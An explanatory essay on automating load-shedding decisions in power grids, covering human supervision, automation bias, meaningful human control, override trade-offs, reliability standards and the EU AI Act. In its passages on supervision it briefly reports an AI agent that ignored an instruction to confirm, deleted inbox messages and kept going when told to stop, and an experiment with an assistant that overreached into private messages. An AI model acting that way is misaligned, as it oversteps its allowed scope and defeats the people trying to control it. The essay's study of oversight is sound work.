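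People preferred the human in all of these areas, whether they learned that the decision had turned out well or badly. They thought humans were better able to reason and to feel. People chose the machine when the researchers described it as an expert and the human as inexperienced, but not when both had about the same expertise. A machine that expressed more emotion seemed better able to feel, but people still didn't want it to decide. They were more willing to let a machine advise a doctor, though at least a third wanted the doctor to decide without a machine's advice.

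The surveys covered decisions affecting other people, but not responsibility or blame. None of the scenarios Dinerstein describes was about power cuts, and people answered before chatbots were in common use, so opinions may have changed. Someone who says in a survey that humans should decide may also still go along with a machine's recommendation to save effort. Danaher cites research on this tendency, which is called "automation bias".

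The findings are still useful to a utility because they suggest that residents could object to an automated decision even if it was a good one. The objection may not be justified, because a preference for human judges could lead to more deaths if the machine were better.

### Whether people can keep the choice of values

The one firm limit Moor accepts is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them take priority. These include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. We judge every other decision by them and, because these are basic, we have nothing further by which to judge a change to them. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we shouldn't let them replace those ends, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

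Moor says that the limit still leaves computers a great deal to decide. People also have a continuing duty to ask how competent the machine is, what evidence there is for this, and why using it is better than using a person. Moor warns that economic pressure will discourage them from asking. In the town, the limit would require people to set the value of an expected death but allow the program to choose the feeder.

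Johnson (2025), the philosopher who compared computer systems to landmines, objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that people can't keep the choice of values for themselves in this way, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. The squared costs in load-shedding software and the five-year limit in the liver score support this objection, because each can change who loses out even if the people who chose it were thinking only about mathematics or data.

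The objection is strong against anyone who thinks that people can write down their values first and leave the rest to engineers. It is less damaging if Moor's limit is about who has the final say, because people can often work out what priorities a program is applying and then change them. On the town's original figures, a program that trades only money against deaths cuts Hill instead of Flats only if it assigns a cost of at least $15 million to each expected death. If a learned model that nobody can read made that cut when the regulator had approved a figure of $10 million, it would be applying a priority that no person had chosen. Testers could estimate the model's figure more narrowly by running it on a few dozen invented shortages, and could also check whether its choices were consistent. Such tests can't reveal every value in a program, since the tester has to think of the right cases.

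Moor's limit is also hard to apply to a program that learns values from people's answers, like the neighbourhood energy agents that ask their users to settle conflicts. No single answer sets a basic priority, but after a thousand answers the program has learned a rate for trading comfort against fairness that nobody approved as a whole. Reviewing that rate from time to time would be safer than assuming that it reflects the users' values because they supplied the answers.

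### Decisions that call for a person

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, considers a machine that doesn't exist yet, one with every capacity that moral agency requires but no feelings. If we don't mind which of two equally good doctors makes a decision, perhaps we shouldn't mind whether a person or this machine makes it. Preferring the person might seem like prejudice in favour of our own species.

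Semler rejects this conclusion, despite defending the possibility of moral agents without consciousness. Semler's reason is that a human decision-maker has interests that matter morally and feels emotions, while the machine has at most something that functions like emotion. Semler argues that these differences matter where a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility. For example, a manager who regrets a death can sincerely apologise to the family. The argument doesn't depend on people making better decisions.

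Making the machine conscious wouldn't necessarily help. Jenkins and Purves (2016) point out in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that a machine without consciousness may lack empathy, but creating one with moral status to do our bidding would raise new worries.

The argument from dignity supports a similar conclusion without relying on hypothetical future machines. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when a judge sentences someone to life in prison, or a doctor makes a life-changing decision about a patient, the person affected deserves a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for their life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and argues that a machine can't do it, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. An official's signature on the machine's output may not be enough either, if the official never really considers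 the case. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop exercising moral judgement and feeling responsible for their society.

A critic could reply that a wrongly imprisoned person would rather have had an accurate machine than a judge who felt the weight of the mistake. This seems right when the machine is much more accurate, and Susienka's argument is most persuasive when machine and judge are about equally accurate. The argument also depends on an existing relationship, such as the one between doctor and patient. Susienka sets aside decisions that people must make in a hurry.

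For both reasons, the argument has little force against letting a program choose feeders. Nobody in the control room has a relationship with the 5,000 households on Flats, and an official choosing by hand would also see them as a row in a table. But the argument applies quite well to some decisions the utility makes about individuals. If a woman with an oxygen machine asks to join the list of protected customers, she is asking the utility to consider her own situation, and it usually has days to do so. Software could check her form and estimate her risk. But a person should read her case before the utility refuses her, and that person should tell her early enough for her to buy a battery or arrange to stay somewhere else.

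## What human supervision can do

A person could usefully supervise the decision on one woman's request for a protected supply, because the utility has days to consider it. When a power station fails, the utility may have less than a second to respond, so the same person may be unable to supervise that decision.

### Three positions for a person

A person can supervise a control system in three ways:

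- Approving each action. The system proposes a plan, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop".
- Watching with the power to stop. The system acts by itself, but a person can interrupt it or reverse what it did. The usual term is "on the loop".
- Setting the rules beforehand. A person chooses the thresholds, weights and constraints, and the system applies them without asking again. Some writers call this "over the loop".

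The main difference between approving a system's actions and only watching them is what happens if the person does nothing. A system that needs approval waits, while one that is only watched carries on. Waiting is harmless if a program is about to send an email, but during a power shortage it leaves the grid without enough power.

Nobody could approve a relay's action in time. In the earlier example of a 60-hertz grid that suddenly loses 1,000 MW, frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second and reaches a 59.3-hertz threshold in 0.93 seconds. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that US transmission control centres process substation data every few seconds and that their operators make decisions minute by minute. The relay may therefore trip before the operator's screen shows a problem.

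| Situation | Time available | What a person can do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of a power station | A second or so | Set thresholds and choose feeders beforehand | The relays trip |
| Overloaded lines that could start a cascade | Seconds to a few minutes | Watch, and sometimes stop a plan | The program carries out its plan |
| Foreseen shortage with rotating cuts | Minutes to hours | Approve the plan and change it later | The grid stays short, unless a fallback takes over |

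Even in a shortage that lasts all evening, an operator may not have time to approve every switching operation. If a large utility keeps 100 feeders off at once, for 30 minutes each, it makes 200 disconnections and 200 reconnections an hour, or one operation every nine seconds. An operator could approve the schedule and look closely at a few feeders, but if asked to approve each operation, would end up doing so without reading it.

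Other work competes for the operator's attention. Kroposki, in the slides *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour and says operators most need help in emergencies. He also expects more automation in future control rooms, especially for emergencies. That makes sense, but it means operators will rely on software most when they have the least time to check it.

### Meaningful human control

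The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

They argue that being in the loop isn't enough to give a person control. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on has almost no control over what happens. The same is true of someone who can influence only the less important parts of a process, or who doesn't understand what the machine can do.

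Their account adapts a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. For automated systems, this becomes two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
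- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes meaningful human control as something people can have even when they aren't operating the system. An under-frequency relay could therefore be under such control if the engineers who set it understood how it works, had good reasons for the setting and accepted responsibility for it. An optimiser might lack meaningful human control even if an operator clicks "Accept" on every plan.

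Tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons were different. The town's optimiser partly meets this condition, because its plan changes when the figures for expected deaths change. But it doesn't respond to a new care home on Flats until someone updates those figures. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the "system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around the software. The utility could therefore fix this failure without changing the code, by making someone responsible for finding out about new care homes.

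A system can also follow people's immediate intentions while failing their longer-term aims. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes this distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Suppose an operator tells the optimiser to cut 10 MW and keep Hospital on. It does so in ten shortages, cutting Flats every time. If the utility also wanted no district to bear all the cuts, the optimiser has followed each instruction but failed that longer-term aim. An operator who judges one plan at a time might never notice the pattern.

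It is also not enough for the system to follow whatever its owner cares about. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* reports an argument that the reasons that count are those that really justify an action, not those that merely motivate someone. On this view, a program that faithfully served a utility company's wish to avoid compensation claims wouldn't be under meaningful control.

Kozlovski also raises the problem that reasons may not settle which option is best. In the town, the program cuts Flats if an expected death counts for less than $15 million and Hill if it counts for slightly more. A regulator who thinks that anything from $10 million to $16 million is defensible has no decisive reason to prefer either plan, but the program still returns only one. It would be better if the program also reported when its answer changes within the regulator's range, so that the utility could rotate the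 cut or have a person choose.

The tracing condition isn't met if the only person involved is an operator who has an "Accept" button but no list of care homes. Kozlovski makes a similar point about the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Naming the safety driver as responsible wouldn't be enough to meet the condition, because the driver would also need suitable training and a practical way to act on that responsibility.

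By design, the theory does not specify how much the responsible person must understand. Engineers know the learned load-shedding model only from tests, so tracing seems to require either a deeper understanding of the model or a firm limit on what it can do.

### Whether supervisors catch errors

A system can formally meet both conditions even if the person supervising it misses its mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human supervision. Green found that they assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably.

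One cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It leads people to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Explanations and training have a poor record of improving human supervision. Some studies found that explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias has persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output. Green also warns that requiring a human supervisor can make a bad algorithm look safe and shift blame onto junior staff, creating a moral crumple zone.

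Loss of skill is a slower problem. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. An operator who has accepted the program's plans for five years has had little practice at planning, but will have to plan when the program fails, probably in an unusual emergency. The experiments described below each lasted minutes or hours, so they can't measure this loss of skill.

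Green's conclusion has two limits. By "human oversight", Green means a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so the criticism doesn't apply to people who set rules beforehand. Much of the evidence also comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Where experts did tasks like their real work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

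Even experts can be misled by an AI's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments help show when people go along with a mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

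When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have seen this for themselves, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. This is encouraging for utilities that train their operators, but it doesn't prove that training caused the gap, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds. Both groups failed to switch after correct advice about equally often, although some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

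*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to comparing the three supervisory positions. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

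People who approved every action blocked only 59.6% of the excessive ones, and those helped by the AI reviewer blocked 53.9%. The group that set rules did worst, blocking about 20 percentage points fewer than those who approved everything. (Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.)

The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. A utility could easily make the same mistake with a careful-sounding rule such as "consult the operator before cutting a feeder with a care home", which returns a hard choice to someone who may have three minutes to make it. Setting rules beforehand makes use of the extra time only if the rules settle the hard cases.

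Supervisors also need to find out when the system was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI, and could then change their answers. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

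Grid operators see whether frequency recovered, but they get no feedback on whether another district should have lost power instead. An operator could therefore come to trust the program's choice of district simply because it always gets the physics right.

In a common design, the software handles routine cases and passes uncertain ones to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones, but also 61% of the wrong ones. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, and made no reliable difference on the others. If a utility wants an independent opinion, it should get the operator's view before showing them the software's plan.

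*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct errors when correcting took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. In a control room, an operator may be able to accept a plan with one click, but refusing it means building another under pressure. Showing two or three workable alternatives on screen would make refusing easier.

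### What is known about control rooms

No published controlled trial seems to have tested whether working grid operators catch errors made by load-shedding software. The closest evidence comes from simulated factories. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), 48 volunteers, most of them students, dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended actions.

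The group with AI support performed better overall and felt less frustrated, though it was no faster in the most complex of the three scenarios. But its members scored lower when researchers interrupted them to ask what was happening in the plant and what would happen next. They rated their own understanding of the situation no lower than the other group did, so a supervisor who has lost track of events may not realise it. The experiment didn't test whether participants would have noticed bad advice.

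How instructions are presented may matter even without AI. In *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, 46 people responded to alarms using paper or digital procedures, and those with paper were slightly more aware of the situation.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools used in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded power lines and leaves the choice to them. A trial that gave operators some deliberately faulty plans would show whether choosing among plans helps them catch errors.

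### When an override makes things worse

Moor's point that the power to override isn't always valuable also applies to decisions that leave time for one. Suppose a fraction p of the program's plans are bad. The operator replaces a fraction c of the bad plans with good ones, but also replaces a fraction a of the good plans with bad ones. If each correction prevents harm H and each mistake adds harm h, overrides help only if

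p × c × H > (1 − p) × a × h

Suppose 5 plans in 100 are bad, and the operator corrects 60% of them but spoils 10% of the good ones. The operator fixes 3 plans and spoils 9.5, so the number of bad plans rises from 5 to 11.5. If all errors are equally harmful, the operator reduces total harm only by spoiling fewer than 3.2% of the good plans. An operator who spoils 10% still reduces total harm if the program's errors are more than 3.2 times as harmful as the operator's, which is possible if the program sometimes fails catastrophically.

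A better program makes this harder. If only 1 plan in 100 is bad, the same operator must spoil no more than 0.6% of the good ones, or supervision will do more harm than good.

Most evidence about real overrides comes from courts. Green reports that US judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates. Judges also tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some judges outperform the algorithm, and Green mentions child welfare staff who caught many of an algorithm's errors. A blanket ban on overrides would prevent these people from correcting the algorithm.

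People can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

An operator who overrides a load-shedding plan to spare one district must cut power to another, because the grid still needs the same reduction. If someone on Hill persuades the operator by phone to spare the district, the residents who would lose power instead won't know to phone too. An operator who hears only from Hill will probably favour people who know whom to call. The screen should therefore show who would lose power under the new plan before the operator confirms it.

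Operators have the strongest case for an override when they know a relevant fact that is missing from the program's data, such as the arrival of a resident with an oxygen machine. They have a much weaker case when they have the same figures the program used and just feel the plan is wrong. A utility could ask operators to name the missing fact when they change a plan. It should still let them stop a plan that looks dangerous without fully explaining why, because early signs of a software fault may be hard to describe.

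### What supervision needs in order to work

Supervisors need enough time to check a plan before approving it. If an operator needs eight minutes to read the plan, check the list of vulnerable customers and make one phone call, a five-minute window makes approval a formality. The utility should use drills to measure how long these checks take. Where the window is too short, people should do the checking before winter, when they have weeks to run the program on invented shortages and see who loses power.

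Supervisors also need information from outside the program. An operator who checks a plan only against the program's own figures can find errors in its calculations but can't tell whether the figures are wrong. The list of care homes should come from another source, such as the local council, and frequency readings from a separate instrument. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that supervisors are usually either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. A power engineer may be neither an expert on vulnerable residents nor trained to spot a failing neural network, so a utility may need more than one kind of supervisor.

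Operators' authority has to include a stop button that works even if the agent ignores instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. For a language-model agent, the stop button should therefore cut the agent's connection to the switches. Operators also need to know that their managers will support a reasonable refusal that turns out badly, because otherwise the safest choice for the operator is always to accept what the system proposes.

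Practice should include making plans without the program, so that operators keep the skill, and spotting plans that trainers have deliberately made faulty. Trainers can tell the operators afterwards which plans were faulty, feedback they don't get from real shortages. The utility can also use the results to estimate c and a. If operators caught 6 of 20 faulty plans and rejected 15 of 100 good ones, the utility would have good reason to change the arrangement before relying on it.

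Finally, operators need a safe fallback, because switching off a load-shedding program doesn't end the shortage. The town could use a fixed list with short rotations that protects Hospital and that the regulator approved in advance. This would probably be a worse plan than the optimiser's best, but staff could carry it out without the program. The utility should switch to it when the program finds no permitted plan, when its data are too old, or when the operator refuses a plan and has no time to make another. Under-frequency relays should stay armed throughout, with enough feeders still connected for them to cut, as Texas utilities tried to ensure in 2021.

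A fallback can also restrict a system that is still running. In the simulated plant, Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the learned model's advice only if it fell within a range set by a more interpretable model, and otherwise used the interpretable model's advice. Grid software could do the same. If the swing equation implied a shortage of 900 to 1,100 MW and the learned model's advice was to cut 3,000 MW, the software would ignore that advice and cut 1,000 MW from the fixed list. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it works even when no person could step in.

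## Public approval, records, rules and redress

People choose a utility's fallback list and its formula long before a shortage. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For load shedding, this duty should begin before the utility switches the program on, while residents of Flats can still object and the regulator can still change the weights.

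### Who sets the priorities

In Australia, the national market operator decides how much demand to cut, and the local network company decides where. Powercor, one of these companies, says in *Load shedding* that its staff review the types of customer on the network every year and give priority to areas with critical customers, such as major hospitals and water pumping stations. Areas that are mainly residential lose power first, typically for one to two hours. Powercor warns that it probably cannot keep the power on for an individual who relies on life-support equipment.

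Residents could fairly ask why Powercor cuts power to homes first. In the Australian regulator's 2024 survey, households valued a lost kilowatt-hour more than commercial or industrial customers did, so an optimiser using those values would tend to cut homes last. Powercor's order may still be right, because a survey of customers' own losses leaves out the wider harm to a city when its water pumps stop. But the company's own staff are the ones judging whose losses matter.

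California gives the regulator a larger role. Its Public Utilities Commission keeps a list of essential customers, such as hospitals, police stations and prisons, which utilities normally exempt from rotating outages. Outsiders can argue about such a list in the regulator's proceedings. In the four-feeder town, though, the list would protect only Hospital and leave open the choice among Hill, Flats and Offices.

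A legislature can also set part of the order in which users lose power. Texas did so in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers users of 75 MW or more, many of them data centres. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand during load shedding, with exceptions for critical industrial and gas sites. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell large users with substantial backup generation to run it or reduce demand. Texas utilities had rarely disconnected customers of this size before.

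If a grid were 1,000 MW short and five data centres could each give up 100 MW, about 250,000 homes using 2 kW each could keep their power. A data centre with working generators may lose little. But a site's size is only a crude guide to the harm done by cutting its power, since one large site might store hospital records while another trains a chatbot. The rule also doesn't cover a 74 MW site, and the law doesn't set an order of priority among neighbourhoods.

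If nobody else chooses the settings, the software company's defaults apply. If the optimiser ships with every weight set to 1, the town gets the four-way tie, and the order of names in the data file determines who loses power. If the default is $10 million per expected death, a utility that never opens the settings will cut power to Flats, whereas a default of $16 million would lead it to cut power to Hill. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the program not to run until the utility has entered a figure and the name of whoever approved it.

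### Giving residents a say

A referendum would be a poor way to choose the district. The other three feeders have 6,000 households and Flats has 5,000, so if each household had one vote, the others could make Flats take every cut. People could choose more fairly if they voted on rules before they knew which districts each rule favoured. Even then, a minority would need a guarantee that no vote could remove, such as a limit on how many shortages in a row can fall on the same feeder.

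Residents need to see results as well as formulas, because few people could tell from Σ wᵢsᵢ what would happen to their street. A table showing hours without power and expected deaths in each district over twenty hypothetical shortages would be easier to understand. Texas has required summer and winter load-shedding exercises since 2021, and a regulator could publish such a table after each one.

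Consultation can fail even when someone raises the right objection, as happened with the early warning about the British liver score's five-year limit. The regulator should therefore have to answer each substantial objection in public before it approves a formula. This wouldn't guarantee a good answer, but it would keep the objection on the public record.

### North American reliability standards

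NERC writes binding reliability standards for the North American grid, and in the United States FERC approves them. The standard on automatic load shedding, PRC-006, requires regional planners to design relay schemes that can handle a shortage of up to 25% of demand. Planners must reassess the design at least every five years. If part of the grid separates and its frequency falls to the relays' first threshold, they must assess within a year how the scheme performed.

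A separate standard, EOP-011, covers cuts that operators make by hand. Even before 2021, operators' plans had to minimise overlap between circuits for manual cuts and circuits with relays. The version in force since October 2024 requires plans to minimise overlap with circuits that serve loads critical to the grid, and to identify and prioritise critical gas infrastructure. Operators may use relay circuits for manual cuts only when conditions warrant it. The standard also extends planning duties to the local companies that open many of the switches.

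These changes address the Texas utilities' mistake of cutting power to gas wells and compressors that supplied power stations. They may make rotation harder, because each newly protected circuit leaves fewer to share the cuts. The standards are also meant to keep the grid running, not to ensure fairness between customers, so a utility that cut off Flats in every shortage could comply with both.

### Which load-shedding systems count as AI in Europe

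The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that only carry out fixed rules written by people. Under-frequency relays and software that works down a priority list are therefore not AI under the Act.

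It is harder to tell whether the optimiser counts as AI under the Act. The Commission's guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something AI, but exclude systems that improve or approximate well-established optimisation methods, on the grounds that these don't go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines treat many years of use as a sign of this. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from an Irish civil liberties group, objects that the exclusion contradicts the Act's explanatory text, under which learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, includes a category for AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so lawmakers evidently expect at least some optimisers to count.

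The exclusion could cover the learned load-shedding model, even though that model is much harder to inspect than the optimiser it imitates. The guidelines exclude machine-learning models that approximate functions in optimisation problems while maintaining performance, and they mention learned approximations that speed up the work. This closely matches a neural network that imitates an optimiser. A regulator could reasonably object that such a network hasn't been in established use for many years and doesn't reliably maintain performance in unfamiliar cases. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

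| System | Is it AI under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Under-frequency relay | No |
| Priority list in software | No |
| Conventional optimiser | Unclear |
| Learned model that imitates the optimiser | Unclear, but the guidelines' wording suggests not |
| Language-model agent | Yes |

All five could cut power to the same street. New York's utility regulator uses a broader definition that covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. An ordinary optimiser seems to meet this definition. For load shedding, an even better rule would apply the duties to any decision to disconnect people, whatever technology is used to make it.

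### When grid software is high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience where safety isn't involved, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

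The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, define the category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of critical infrastructure and a member state has designated its user as a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

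A program that opens switches to stop a grid from collapsing seems clearly to be a safety component. The case is less clear for a program that only picks which feeders to disconnect after an operator has decided how much load to cut. The amendment lets the vendor define the program's intended purpose, and the vendor might describe it as minimising cost. But if a fault in the program could black out a hospital, the rule about dangerous failures should still apply.

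The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle whether automated control systems are high-risk. A system that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A system that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision isn't high-risk either, even though the Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability. This classification relies heavily on the supervisor, although people in experiments often accept a machine's mistakes.

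Even with better examples, the test would be limited because it concerns failure, and an optimiser that cuts off Flats ten times in a row may be working exactly as its designers intended.

### Oversight duties, logs and start dates

The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must have people with the necessary competence, training and authority supervise it. A utility that gave its operator an "Accept" button but no list of care homes would arguably fail to meet these requirements.

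High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the three purposes these logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the maker monitor the system after sale, and monitoring its operation. Helping an injured person find out what happened isn't among them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provision requiring makers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that the same minimum applies to users, who must also report serious incidents.

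Six months is too short a time to keep a power grid's logs. A utility could delete the record of a January shortage in July, and the next winter nobody could use the logs to check whether the program had cut power to the same district twice. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, which for load shedding should mean at least as long as the formula is in use.

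None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for electricity systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it belongs to certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a program in November 2027 could run it for decades without having to meet these duties. Changing the value of an expected death from $10 million to $16 million would move the power cut to another district, but it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change in design.

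### A record that can reconstruct a choice

To find out why a program cut a particular feeder, an investigator would need:

- the measurements the program received, with times, and its forecast of the shortage
- the weights, constraints and data on vulnerable users, with the date someone last checked each figure and the name of whoever approved it
- the version of the software or trained model
- the chosen plan, the best few rejected plans, and the cheapest plan that would have spared each district
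- what the operator saw, how long they had, and what they changed and why
- which switches opened, and how long each feeder stayed off

An optimiser can't usefully record every option when there are hundreds of millions, so it should record the cheapest plan that would have spared each district. In the care home case, the cheapest plan that spared Flats was to cut power to Hill instead. The utility could then tell Flats residents that it had cut their power to save $80,000 under its formula, which counts deaths at the approved value.

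The record should allow someone outside the utility to run the program again, get the same plan, and then change one figure at a time. In the care home case, the program would cut Hill if an investigator either corrected the estimate of deaths on Flats or raised the value of an expected death to $16 million. The investigator would learn that the data error was enough to cause the wrong cut and that the result also depended on a contestable value.

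Rerunning a neural network reproduces its answer but doesn't explain it. An investigator would do better to run the original optimiser on the same emergency and see how far its answer differs from the network's. A language-model agent may not give the same answer twice, so the utility has to save the agent's messages, the calculations it requests and their results as they are produced.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, October 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, or to explain its actions. Wilden also reports that AI outputs which nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

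New York's Public Service Commission is starting by finding out what AI its utilities use. On 17 September 2026, it opened an inquiry that gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities will also have to report twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

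The uses reported so far mostly have little to do with load shedding. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* mentions predicting outages and demand, inspecting equipment, serving customers and analysing drone images of vegetation. An inventory is still useful, because a regulator can't ask for the records of a program it doesn't know about. But an inventory shows only that a program exists, so the commission would also need a log like the one above to learn why a program cut power to one street and not the next.

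### Reviewing the harm and explaining it

After a shortage, official reviews tend to concentrate on whether the grid survived and why supply ran short. In Texas, the work of finding out which neighbourhoods had lost power fell largely to university researchers and journalists, who relied partly on satellite images. A regulator could make this unnecessary by requiring each utility to submit outage times by feeder within a month of a shortage. An independent reviewer could then compare them with census data, deaths and the register of people with medical equipment. The reviewer shouldn't be the body that approved the formula, since it would be judging its own decision.

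Residents have only a limited right to an explanation. The AI Act lets people obtain a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. But the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* excludes high-risk systems in the critical infrastructure category. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* confirms that the exclusion covers safety components in electricity supply. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act can still complain to the national authority.

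The Act also exempts utilities from assessing how systems in this category affect fundamental rights before using them, and makers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. Security may justify keeping the register private, but it seems a weaker reason for not telling a family why their street lost power, since the outage was public knowledge. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need explanations so that they can challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. It discusses decisions about individuals, such as credit and insurance, whereas load shedding usually affects a whole feeder. A utility could therefore publish one explanation for each feeder, which would be much cheaper than writing thousands of letters.

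### Claims in the Texas courts

People who suffered in the Texas blackouts have had little success in court. In June 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which stops people from suing a state without its consent. The cases before the court were commercial disputes, but the ruling also shields ERCOT from claims over the storm. The majority treated ERCOT as an arm of the state because the state's utility commission has complete authority over it. The dissenting justices objected that ERCOT is a private corporation. That December, a Houston appeals court held that companies generating power for the wholesale market owed no legal duty to retail customers.

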